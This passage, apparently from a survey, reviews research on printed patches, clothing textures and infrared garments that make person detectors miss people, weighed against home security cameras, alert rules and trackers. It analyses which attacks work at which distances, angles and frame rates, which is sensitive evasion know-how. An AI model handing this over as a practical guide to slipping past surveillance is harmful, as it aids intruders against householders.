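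A patch on the chest also does nothing when the wearer turns round. Covering the whole shirt with copies of the patch helps less than one would expect, because from most angles the camera sees parts of two adjacent copies, and the pattern was not optimised for that. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this loss with the Leuven patch in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. The detector's average precision rose from 35.2% with the whole patch to 82.7% with pieces cut at random from a tiled version.

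The researchers solved this by optimising a texture in which every piece works by itself. At each step, the program cut a random piece from the repeating pattern, sometimes across a join, and changed the pattern to lower the detector's score for that piece. The researchers had the texture printed on cloth and sewn into garments. Three people wore these while turning slowly in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The averages below cover nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

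| Garment, tested on YOLOv2 | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Clothing with random colours | 9.2% |
| Skirt | 28.7% |
| T-shirt | 77.1% |
| Dress | 89.3% |

Most of the differences come from how much cloth the camera sees. The texture worked in almost every frame from the front and back, but it was weaker from the side, where less fabric is visible. Textures built against other detectors reached 93.0% on Faster R-CNN and 70.1% on YOLOv3, though Hu and colleagues first halved the size of the pictures given to YOLOv3.

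Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, designed clothing to look ordinary and evade detection from all sides. They chose camouflage because people already wear it. Their program arranged coloured blotches on a computer model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. It viewed the model from many angles and concentrated on those where the detector still gave high scores. Earlier researchers had used a similar method for a rigid 3D-printed turtle, but this program also had to bend and stretch the simulated cloth. People who rated the finished clothes found them nearly as natural as everyday ones.

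### Superpixel patches and a fairer test

Even a well-optimised pattern loses detail when the camera is further away, because neighbouring colours blend together. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to make patterns that depend less on fine detail. They grouped the patch's pixels into superpixels, which are small, irregular regions of a single colour. The program redraws these regions at every step of the optimisation, so it can adjust their borders as well as their colours. When the researchers instead optimised an ordinary patch first and simplified it afterwards, the simplified patch was weaker than the original.

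They built two superpixel patches against YOLOv2 and also tested them on other detectors. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of some of these detectors on photographs with the patches pasted on. YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x are the smallest and largest versions of a later YOLO detector, and DETR uses a transformer, a more recent type of network.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5n | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
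| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 92.2 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 94.5 | 77.7 |
| Leuven patch | 25.0 | 34.6 | 80.7 | 72.6 | 51.2 |
| First superpixel patch | 22.2 | 27.5 | 78.3 | 68.9 | 48.9 |
| Second superpixel patch | 16.3 | 33.9 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 50.6 |

The superpixel patches are better than the Leuven patch in every column, though by less than three points on DETR and YOLOv5x. The Leuven patch did better on YOLOv5s, which is not in the table. Model size seems to matter more than the choice of patch. All three patches cut the smallest YOLOv5 to about a third of its clean result, while the largest kept more than three quarters.

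The test rig may be the more useful contribution. Two people never stand in quite the same way, so comparing the shirts they wear also partly compares their postures. Bagley and colleagues replaced the people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and mounted a screen in front of each one. The screen showed the patches one after another in exactly the same place, as well as a black rectangle and random noise for comparison. They filmed each cut-out from two to nine metres away and from a range of angles, then averaged the highest detection score in each frame.

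The superpixel patches lowered the score more than the Leuven patch at most distances and angles. But the results varied widely between neighbouring positions, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A patch also has some advantages on a screen, which is flat, never creases and gives off its own light. The rig is therefore good for comparing patterns, but it can't be used to predict how well a shirt would work in a dark garden.

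Results were worse in tests with real people, where both the superpixel patch and the Leuven patch failed under most of the turns and shifts in position that the researchers tried. They also tested the patches physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Few papers mention such failures, so a reader who sees only the published successes will overestimate how well patches transfer to other detectors.

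### Garments and detectors in 2026

The newest work mostly concerns whole outfits. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds a camouflage texture from small tiles, so that the program can adjust both the tiles and their arrangement. It reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, probably measured on rendered images, since the paper treats the sewn clothes as a separate check. It reports that the sewn clothes were effective at various distances and angles.

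*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that lowers the detector's confidence score, as such patches usually do, but also shifts the box away from the person and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes. These additions are effective on a benchmark, where a badly placed box counts as a miss. Their value to a burglar is doubtful, because a home system will still send an alert if a high-scoring "person" box appears half a metre to the left of the intruder, unless the shift moves the box out of the owner's motion zone.

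*VFACamou* (2026) tests clothing textures on newer detectors than most papers do. In one comparison, the Leuven method scores 47.78 against YOLOv8 and 0.12 against YOLOv9. On the same scale, the more recent UV-Attack scores 36.96 and 5.08. These are probably success rates in percent, since UV-Attack scores higher on most of the detectors. Both attacks score much lower against YOLOv9, even though the two detectors belong to the same family and appeared about a year apart, so a result on one is weak evidence about the other. An owner can rarely find out which detector a camera uses, let alone whether anyone has tested it.

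### Three measures that don't agree

Recall is the share of real people that the detector finds at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a person. A higher threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds into one number, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack worked, but the definitions of a trial and a success can vary between studies.

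The three measures can give opposite results for the same pattern. Suppose a shirt lowers the detector's confidence score for every wearer from 0.9 to 0.6, and the detector draws no false boxes. Average precision stays at 100%, because every person still scores above everything else in the picture. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is also 100% and the attack never succeeds, but at 0.7 recall falls to zero and the attack always succeeds. For a homeowner, the most useful measure is recall at the camera's own threshold.

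Wu and colleagues noticed that their patterned shirts often caused the detector to split a person into several smaller boxes. The extra boxes lowered average precision considerably, but the detector had still found someone, which could be enough to raise an alert at home.

The studies of printed patterns also differ in what they count as a success.

| Study | When the attack counts as a success | Threshold |
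| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | The detector misses the wearer and finds the companion | 0.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | No box on the wearer; a box over less than half counts as partial | A raw score of 0 for YOLOv2 |
| Hu and colleagues, full-garment texture | No box matches the wearer's true outline box closely enough | Average of 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *VFACamou* | The detector doesn't find the person in that frame | Depends on the detector |

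Hu and colleagues' rule can count an attack as successful even when the detector draws a box around the wearer's head and shoulders, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be at a front door. Their average over nine thresholds also includes 0.8 and 0.9, which few owners would choose because a camera set that high would miss many people in ordinary clothes.

The baselines also differ. Thys and Bagley used the detector's own boxes on clean photographs as the ground truth, so the clean result is 100%, and people the detector missed in those photographs are left out of the test. Wu and colleagues used boxes drawn by human annotators, and YOLOv2 scored only 63.6% on their clean photographs. Their patch reduced that to 10.7%, which can't be compared directly with the 16.3% for the second superpixel patch because that attack started from 100%.

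Three groups tested the Leuven patch against YOLOv2 on the same public test photographs and got very different results, although all three used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. The average precision was 2.1% in the 2021 study of natural-looking patches, 35.2% in the 2022 study of full-garment textures and 25.0% in the tests by Bagley and colleagues. Differences in the size of the pasted patch could explain much of this variation. In the 2021 study, Hu and colleagues varied the size of their own patch, and average precision ranged from 95% with the smallest to below 2% with the largest. A new pattern may therefore beat an old one by ten points because its patch was slightly larger, unless the same group tested both under the same conditions.

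## From a missed frame to a missed intruder

The cardboard plate that Thys and colleagues tested could hide a person from one detector, but an unflagged intrusion takes more than that. Five things have to be true:

1. The pattern still works after printing, at the distance and angle and in the light in which the camera sees it.
2. It works on a model that the attacker has not seen.
3. It works for as long as the intruder is in view.
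4. No other sensor reports the person.
5. Nobody looks at the live picture or the recording in time to act.

All five conditions have to hold during the same break-in. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones above it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. These figures are only illustrative. An attacker can raise several of the chances at once by choosing a dark house with a single camera.

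The last two conditions depend on the house and the people in it. A door contact can register an entry without a person detector, and an owner with alarm fatigue may not look at alerts. The first three depend on the pattern and the model, and researchers have tested all three.

### Printing, distance, angle and light

A visitor at a video doorbell stands within a metre or two of the lens, while somebody climbing the back fence may be ten metres from the nearest camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, reports measurements only at doorbell range. The researchers printed a patch 24 centimetres square and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, running 20 trials of each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera.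 The paper treats 1.5 metres as long range for surveillance, which is hard to accept for anything but a doorbell. It reports that the detector failed completely against volunteers who wore patches in offices and corridors, yet it calls the results at 30 degrees only "acceptable".

Distance matters because the patch looks smaller from farther away. Suppose a camera has a horizontal field of view of 88 degrees, and its software shrinks the picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 416 before running the detector. A 24-centimetre patch is then about 35 pixels wide at 1.5 metres, 9 pixels at 6 metres and less than 2 pixels at 30 metres. To look as large at 6 metres as at 1.5, the patch would have to be 96 centimetres wide, about twice the width of a person's chest.

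A military field test ran into this limit. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) for *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors, which is the best possible case for an attack. When software pasted the patches into the pictures, the detection rate fell to nearly zero. The printed patches still distracted the detectors at low heights, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at lower heights, success depended partly on how it was defined. At 100 feet, the detectors saw the Jeep as two objects instead of one, an error that might still lead to an alert at home.

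The test was also difficult for the detectors. Two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind pose less risk to military systems than academic papers imply, partly because cheaper tricks often work better. Their remark that a patch might have to be as large as a football field concerns aircraft many kilometres away, so it has little bearing on a garden, where few distances exceed 30 metres.

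Clothing gives a pattern more area than a chest patch does. In *AdvSerial*, a July 2026 study of street surveillance, Huang, Ren and colleagues optimised a texture that covered about 85% of a simulated body, then had it printed on real garments. They filmed the wearer with a Hikvision security camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. As the wearer walked between 5 and 30 metres from the outdoor camera in good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave scores below 0.5. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, were more reliable at close range and got worse further away.

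Distance therefore helped this attack, at least up to 30 metres, which is about where the patches on the Jeep stopped working. The two results are compatible because a distant person also loses detail, so the detection score starts closer to the threshold and a weaker pattern can push it under. Far enough away, the camera can't resolve the pattern at all. Viewing direction was a bigger problem for the garments. At 3 metres, the success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 dropped close to zero in a few directions behind the wearer, so an intruder might be hidden while approaching the house and visible while leaving, or the reverse if the camera faces the other way.

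Light is harder to simulate than size or angle. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) of Graz University of Technology set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They added a printed patch designed to disrupt YOLOv3's detections from beside the objects. They changed one condition at a time, then tried to reproduce each change in software.

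- Tilting or turning the patch by up to 40 degrees had little effect. Rotating it by more than 20 degrees about a third axis, presumably the line of sight, made it useless, although its designers had included rotations in the optimisation.
- Larger patches worked better, and the pasted version was stronger than the printed one.
- The printed patch stopped working when the picture was overexposed, and the detector did as well as it did without a patch. Darkening the scene made little difference. The pasted patch worked at every brightness.
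- Under coloured light, the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the types of object) was 0.40 with the printed patch. In the closest imitation that software could produce, it was 0.14.

The paper describes the difference between 0.40 and 0.14 as a discrepancy of about 64%. This is a relative difference in one lighting condition, so it doesn't mean that 64% of patches fail in the real world. It does show that even a simulation tuned to match the room can make a patch look much stronger than it is. Schack and colleagues had also fixed the camera's exposure so they could deliberately overexpose the picture. A home camera normally adjusts its exposure automatically, so the patch would probably fail this way less often, except when a security light comes on suddenly.

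Their results are only indirect evidence about intruders, because the patch lay beside the objects instead of on a person. The workshop version of *Breaking the Illusion* reports that the group left out small detectors such as YOLOv3-tiny, which suit cheap devices better, because adapting the patch software to them would have taken too much work.

The camera itself also changes the pattern. Between the sensor and the saved picture, a processor corrects colours, removes noise and sharpens edges, and every manufacturer does this differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, blame this step for much of the instability of earlier patches and for the difficulty of reproducing published attacks. They trained a neural network to imitate the camera's processing, with adjustable settings, and placed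 it between the patch and the detector. One program then changes the patch to hide the person, while another changes the camera settings to make the patch fail. In simplified form, they look for the patch P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

the largest value, over all camera settings c, of [average person score when a camera with settings c films P]

This differs from the usual method of averaging over random changes. Suppose one patch gives a detection score of 0.05 on one camera and 0.70 on another, while a second patch gives 0.45 on both. The first patch has the lower average, 0.375, but with a threshold of 0.5 the second camera still detects the person. Judging each patch by its worst camera favours the second patch, which hides the person from both.

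Wei and colleagues report that their patch hid people on two cameras and four smartphones. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to own the exact camera, though a home camera that compresses its video heavily might still fall outside the range the method imitates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* compared this camera-agnostic method with the Leuven method using pasted patches. The camera-agnostic method did better on seven of eight detectors, but by less than four points of average precision each time, and it did worse on YOLOv4. The comparison could not show the method's main benefit, because the pasted patches never went through a second camera.

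Darkness alone also makes detectors miss people, which complicates all of these results. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, with a person 8 to 12 metres from a camera angled steeply down, the detector missed 5.6% of people in plain clothes on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. With the texture optimised against YOLOv2, it missed 41.7% by day and 79.2% at night. The texture therefore added 36 percentage points by day and 49 at night. The total was almost twice as high at night partly because the detector already missed more people in the dark.

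### A model the attacker has not seen

RAND's report includes a small experiment on how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier, which gives each picture a single label, until it was right 73% of the time on a standard set of small images. They then attacked it by faintly changing every pixel, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
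| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the trained weights | 8% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew none of this still did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. The uninformed attacker trained a substitute model on pictures, and when the researchers blurred those pictures to imitate different equipment, accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. If this held for printed patterns, keeping a camera's model secret would offer very little protection.

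The experiment's result doesn't seem to hold for worn patterns. The experiment used a simple model and altered every pixel digitally, whereas a worn pattern covers only part of a person and has to defeat a detector with many candidate boxes. The results from *AdvSerial* depend heavily on how similar the attacked detector is to the one the texture was made for. The texture that Huang and colleagues optimised against YOLOv5 succeeded about 90% of the time on that detector in simulation and 87% on YOLOv2. But textures made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4 to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, and 16 to 62% on Deformable DETR. In the other direction, the texture made for Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on the YOLO detectors. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would therefore do better to optimise against some models than others.

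Newer detectors were even harder to fool. The table shows the share of people each one detected when those people wore the texture made for YOLOv2 or, for comparison, the Leuven patch. Each of the three detectors is the smallest version in its family.

| Detector | Released | Leuven patch | AdvSerial texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 2023 | 92.0% | 63.8% |
| YOLOv10n | 2024 | 96.7% | 67.1% |
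| YOLOv12n | 2025 | 95.4% | 92.4% |

On YOLOv12n, the new texture was barely better than a patch from 2019. A texture that hides its wearer from YOLOv2 in about 90% of simulated pictures hides the same wearer from YOLOv12n in fewer than 8%. The table shows only that updating a detector can make an already printed pattern less effective. YOLOv12n isn't necessarily safe, because a texture optimised directly against it might do much better.

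The paper's results for Faster R-CNN contradict each other. A separate comparison gives the YOLOv2 texture a 79% success rate on that detector, far above the 4 to 30% in the transfer tests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, neither figure is a good guide to how well the texture transfers between such different designs.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* reports much stronger transfer. Its table gives the average precision of eight detectors against pasted patches made for each of the eight, but the table's heading and the text disagree about which axis shows the detector under attack. On the text's reading, which gives more plausible results, the patch made for YOLOv9 reduced that detector's average precision to 7.0%, and patches made for other detectors reduced it to between 14.8% and 25.7%. Faster R-CNN fell to 28.4% with its own patch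 and to between 32.2% and 44.3% with the others. In all these cases, the attack is less effective when the attacker doesn't know the model, but the detector still performs badly.

The results of the two 2026 papers are hard to reconcile. One tested patches pasted onto a single set of photographs, the other tested textures on simulated bodies, and they used different measures. Still, their results differ enough that neither paper is likely to predict what happens with a particular camera.

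An attacker may not need a pattern that transfers from one model to another, because anyone can buy a popular home camera, unlike a secret military detector, and test patterns on it for months. The main protection is variety. Different makers use different models, an update can change the model overnight, and a burglar often can't tell from the pavement which model a camera uses.

### How many frames the pattern has to survive

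Most attack success rates are calculated per frame, but an intruder has to stay undetected for a whole visit. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a review of the field, argues that hiding a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the system detects the person again later. It concludes that tests on separate frames can't establish how robust a surveillance system is.

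Suppose an intruder takes six seconds to cross a garden and the system analyses ten frames a second, 60 in all. A pattern makes the detector miss him in each frame with a probability of 0.9. If each frame's result is independent of the others, the chance that the detector misses him in all 60 is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, so the attack would almost always fail. Even with a 99% chance of a miss per frame, he would go undetected in only about 55% of attempts.

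However, frames are not independent. A tenth of a second later, the intruder is in nearly the same place, in the same light, with the same folds in his shirt. If the pattern worked in one frame, it will probably work in the next, and when it fails, it will probably fail for several frames in a row. In the most extreme case, all 60 frames of a visit have the same result. With the same miss rate of 0.9 per frame, the pattern then works throughout nine visits out of ten, so the intruder has a 90% chance of crossing the garden unseen.

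Real footage falls somewhere between these extremes. If the 60 frames form six groups of ten, and every frame in a group gives the same result, the detector has only six independent chances to detect the intruder. The probability that it misses him every time is 0.9^6, or about 53%.

Many systems also require more than one detection before they send an alert. Suppose a detector wrongly detects a person in 1% of empty frames, independently from frame to frame. A system that sends an alert after any single detection would give a false alarm in about 45% of 60-frame clips. Requiring three detections in a row reduces that to below 0.01%, but doesn't prevent false alarms from a coat that looks like a person in every frame. The table shows how such rules affect the chance that the system sends no alert about an intruder.

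| How the 60 frames are related | One detection is enough | Any three detections | Three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| Six groups of ten alike | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| All alike | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the pattern succeeds or fails independently in each frame, whether the system misses the intruder depends almost entirely on its alert rule. A pattern that almost never works when one detection triggers an alert almost always works when the system requires three in a row. If the pattern instead succeeds or fails for ten frames at a time, the rule makes no difference, because each failure produces ten detections in a row. A pattern that works intermittently from frame to frame is therefore most useful against a cautious system, which waits for repeated detections before alerting. Frigate's median rule is cautious in a similar way.

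The number of frames analysed matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues note that an attack that succeeds 99% of the time would still leave one correct detection every 3.3 seconds of video, enough for good software to follow a vehicle. Their figure implies 30 analysed frames a second. A small home device that takes one picture a second would make a correct detection only every 100 seconds on average, by which time the intruder is indoors. If slow hardware analyses two frames of the intruder, a miss rate of 0.9 per frame gives him at least an 81% chance of going undetected. An attack's success rate per frame is therefore closest to its success rate per burglary on cheap or battery-powered cameras.

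Combining evidence over time has its own weak points. RAND's report describes the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the system, but it discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. This happened at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so the system never had enough history to predict her path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions. A home system that restarts its count when the label changes from "person" to "dog" would have the same weakness, and patterns that make a detector mislabel their wearer could trigger the restart.

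### A pattern designed to keep working

Most patterns come from an optimisation that treats each picture separately. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that looks at eight consecutive frames of a simulated person in motion. Each frame gets a value S between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the person is well hidden, and a weight w. The penalty is:

1 − (sum of w × S) / (sum of w)

A frame's weight grows with the number of hidden frames immediately before it. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 plus that number. If the detector finds the person only in the second of eight frames, that frame has a weight of 2, all the weights add up to 24, and the penalty is 2/24, or 0.08. If it finds the person only in the last frame, after seven hidden ones, the penalty is 8/36, or 0.22. Both patterns hide the person in seven of the eight frames, but the program gives more priority to fixing a detection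 that breaks a long run.

The researchers then recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, of people making six kinds of movement. The table shows how often the detector found them at a threshold of 0.5. The detector found people in plain clothes every time. The older texture is the full-garment design that Hu and colleagues published in 2022.

| Movement | Older texture | AdvSerial texture |
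| --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| Standing | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Running | 48.9% | 15.8% |
| Turning round | 21.7% | 17.6% |
| Swinging the arms | 61.3% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 53.3% | 35.6% |

The pattern hid its wearer best during sneaking. It worked worst during ordinary walking, because moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's own shape. If detections were independent from frame to frame, the 35.6% detection rate for walking would give the wearer about one chance in 60,000 of going undetected for one second at 25 frames a second. For sneaking, the chance would be 14% for one second and far below 1% for five. The real chances are probably much higher, since misses come in runs, but someone who walks normally up a drive should expect a few detections.

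The comparison with the older texture may be unfair. The new texture was made for YOLOv5n, but the researchers used the original release of the older one, which targets YOLOv2, and the paper is unclear about which detector the older texture was tested against here. The counting method also favours the attack because it treats badly fitting boxes as misses. An analysis of 525 real images avoids this problem by using only the scores. The average score fell from 84% to 39%, and 392 images dropped below the threshold, while 133 stayed above it.

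The paper's figures for how long detection fails come from a simulated road junction with a camera 4.5 metres up. Against YOLOv2, the longest unbroken gap in detection had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29, or 0.4 and 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. An earlier pattern from the same group produced only brief flickers. A gap of a second is long for a published attack, but too short for anyone to get from the gate to the back door. It could be enough against a device that takes one picture a second, if the pictures happened to fall inside the gaps.

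It is also unclear how much of this comes from the new penalty, because the paper does not report gap lengths with and without it. Adding the penalty alone raised the success rate on YOLOv5n from 82.8% to 85.4%, and two other changes brought it to 89.9%, but these rates are for single frames.

### Following a person between detections

A tracker is software that links detections in successive frames into one path, so that a system can treat them as the same person. It can also bridge short gaps in detection. Huang and colleagues tried their texture on four trackers and measured how often tracking failed and how many frames the longest loss lasted.

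| Tracker | Failures, plain clothes | Failures, AdvSerial | Longest loss, plain clothes | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSort | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 | 8 |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend on boxes from the detector and have nothing to link without them. ByteTrack uses low-scoring boxes that other trackers discard, but the texture pushed the scores too low even for ByteTrack. DeepSort's longest loss was 74 frames, or about three seconds at 25 frames a second, which is long enough to matter at a side door. This is much longer than the gaps in the simulated detector test, possibly because this kind of tracker needs several detections before it registers a person.

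The texture did not change the longest loss for QDTrack, which compares the appearance of many regions from frame to frame. The group's earlier pattern disrupted QDTrack more often, in 36.9% of cases. The texture had little effect on SiamRPN++, because that tracker takes a picture of its target and searches for something similar in the next frame, without using a person detector.

SiamRPN++'s result is less reassuring for a home system, though, because such a tracker must first be given a target. If the detector misses the intruder from the moment he enters the picture, the tracker never starts. It would help most against a pattern that fails once, early on, because a single detection at the gate would then be enough to follow him to the door, even if the detector missed him the rest of the way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may be vulnerable to systems that smooth or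 combine results over many frames.

### Tests on a consumer camera

Researchers usually run their own copy of a detector, so their results don't include the decisions a commercial camera makes. *AI'll Be Watching You*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, is an exception. Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined cameras from Wyze, a maker of inexpensive home devices, that run person detection on the camera itself. The software alerted the owner to a person only if the confidence score was above 0.5. A face with the rest of the body masked out did not trigger a detection.

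The researchers used ordinary photographs of other things the camera recognises, rather than an optimised pattern. They pasted these over pictures of people and looked for the combinations that lowered the person score most. They then printed the best ones and held them in front of the camera.

| What the person held | Person score | Other detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph of a car | No person detected | Vehicle, 0.87 |
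| The same picture with the car masked out | 0.82 | None reported |
| A photograph of a dog | 0.45 | Pet, 0.74 |
| The same picture with the dog masked out | 0.81 | None reported |

The masked versions serve as a control because they hide the same part of the body as the photographs. The person still scores above 0.8 in them, so the pictures of the car and the dog must have caused most of the drop in score. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the person holding the dog photograph would have set off an alert.

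Tracey and colleagues did not regard this as a practical attack. The effect was inconsistent, and small changes in the poster's distance or angle could reverse it. They also had far more access than a burglar would, since they could see the confidence scores and, because they controlled the device, change its thresholds and labels. The camera also still reported a vehicle or a pet, so an owner who had turned on alerts for those would have received one, perhaps with a picture of the person holding the poster.

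Their failure to get a consistent effect is weak evidence against optimised patterns, because ordinary photographs are about the crudest method one could try. Guesmi (2024), in *DAP*, describes a patch optimised to work despite creased clothing and changes of pose. It succeeded up to 82% of the time in software against YOLOv7, and 65% of the time physically against YOLOv3-tiny running on smart cameras. The difference doesn't show how much effectiveness is lost in printing, since the two figures come from different detectors. But 65% against a small detector running on a camera is well above anything the car photograph achieved reliably.

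That figure is still a success rate for a detector. So are the results that Huang and colleagues obtained from the Hikvision camera, which supplied the video for the researchers' own detectors to score. Measuring the chance of an unflagged intrusion would require comparing patterned and plain shirts many times on a complete home system and counting the notifications that reach the owner's phone.

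## Night vision, heat cameras and interference with the camera

Researchers tested nearly all the printed patterns described so far on colour pictures, but a burglar at night usually faces a camera in night mode, which records a grey picture by infrared light. The word "infrared" covers two kinds of imaging, which an attacker would have to deceive in different ways.

A near-infrared camera lights the scene with its own lamps, at wavelengths just beyond the visible, and records the reflected light. A thermal camera needs no lamps because it records the heat that every surface radiates. A person appears as a warm shape against a cooler wall. Home cameras with night vision almost always use near-infrared, since an ordinary camera sensor already responds to it. Thermal imaging needs a different sensor and lens, costs far more and is rare in houses.

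| Picture | What the sensor records | What a pattern has to vary | In home cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Reflected visible light | Colour and brightness | Usual by day |
| Near-infrared | Reflected light from the camera's own lamps | How strongly each part returns that light | Usual at night |
| Thermal | Heat radiation from the surface itself | How warm each part looks | Rare |

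The near-infrared studies are therefore the most relevant to homes. The thermal studies matter mainly to people considering a heat camera as a backup. The thermal studies are weak evidence about PIR sensors, which react to heat but don't form an image.

### Why colours disappear at night

By day, a filter in front of a surveillance camera's sensor blocks infrared light, and at night the camera disables the filter and turns on lamps around the lens (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*).

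The picture then loses its colour, because the red, green and blue filters over the sensor's pixels all let through about the same amount of near-infrared. It also loses much of its texture, since dyes that look very different to people reflect near-infrared almost equally. A brightly patterned shirt may come out as one pale, even surface, and an adversarial shirt that depends on printed colours would probably lose its pattern too. Some shirts may keep their pattern because some inks absorb near-infrared, and a camera that switches on a white spotlight instead will record the colours as usual.

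### Clothing made for the camera's own lamps

Niu and colleagues dealt with the loss of colour by using brightness alone. The lamps sit right beside the lens, so a material that reflects light straight back to its source looks glaring white to the camera, while one that absorbs the light looks black. The researchers divided a simulated body into parts and used a program to select which to make bright and which dark.

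The program kept 1,000 arrangements at a time and ran the detector YOLOv5 on pictures of simulated people wearing them. It favoured the arrangements with the lowest average person score, mixed them, flipped a few parts at random and repeated the process. This is a black-box attack because it uses only the detector's scores. A home camera doesn't show its scores to a burglar, so he would still need an arrangement developed on another detector to work on the camera's.

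The researchers then made the clothing and photographed it from all sides at three distances.

| Distance | People detected in ordinary clothes | Success of all-bright clothing | Success of the searched pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m | 100% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 m | 98.8% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 m | 96.3% | 28.3% | 96.4% |

The all-bright clothing is a useful control because it shows that glare alone accounts for only about a third of the misses. The searched pattern averaged 87.9%. It did worse close up because the wearer's head, hands and feet became easier to see and the dark parts no longer looked fully black. Niu and colleagues expect it to suit the longer distances at which surveillance cameras usually work, but they did not report results beyond 5 metres. Very few people wore the clothing.

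The same detector was much harder to fool in software, where the patterns found by search succeeded only 47 to 56% of the time. This is odd, because patterns usually become less effective once printed. The most likely explanation is that the simulation, which used 428 bodies and poses from 25 camera positions each, was a harder test than the photographs.

Retraining the detector on near-infrared pictures made it easier to fool. In software, the best pattern's success rate rose from 56% to 94%, and that of random arrangements of bright and dark parts rose from 13% to 80%. Niu and colleagues blame the lack of variety in near-infrared pictures, in which most clothes look plain and pale. But their retraining set showed only 13 people, so the detector may have become too specialised. A camera maker with night footage from thousands of homes could probably avoid much of this problem.

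The attacker needs no access to the camera, and the clothing can look like ordinary dark clothes to a neighbour. An owner who opened the recording, however, would see a human figure in glaring white and deep black, so the attack depends on nobody looking at the clip. It also depends on the lamps being next to the lens. Niu and colleagues point out that moving them away would stop the bright parts from working but would make the installation bulkier.

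In the later study *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) attacked the recognition of traffic signs rather than people. They projected an invisible infrared pattern onto a sign so that a camera without an infrared filter would misread or miss it. With their main camera in its default position, the attack worked every time indoors and in 80 to 100% of the main outdoor tests, depending on the intended error. It worked less often from some other indoor positions, and only 70% of the time when they tried outdoors to make a yield sign read as a priority road sign. From a moving car, it worked in about 80 to 99% of frames.

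A home camera in night mode also has no working infrared filter, and darkness would make the projection stand out more. But a sign is flat and doesn't move, and the researchers aligned the projection by hand from a fixed position two metres away. A person crossing a garden would move out of the projection. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that the method could also work on face recognition, but their evidence comes from signs. The projection would appear as blotches in the camera's picture, and their countermeasure, built for traffic signs, detected such attacks with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 99%.

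### Hiding from a heat camera

Printed colours make little difference to a thermal camera, because a red patch and a green patch on the same warm shirt have nearly the same temperature. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead made a pattern by fixing small insulating patches inside a coat. The patches held back body heat and appeared as dark squares in the thermal image. The coat looked normal from outside.

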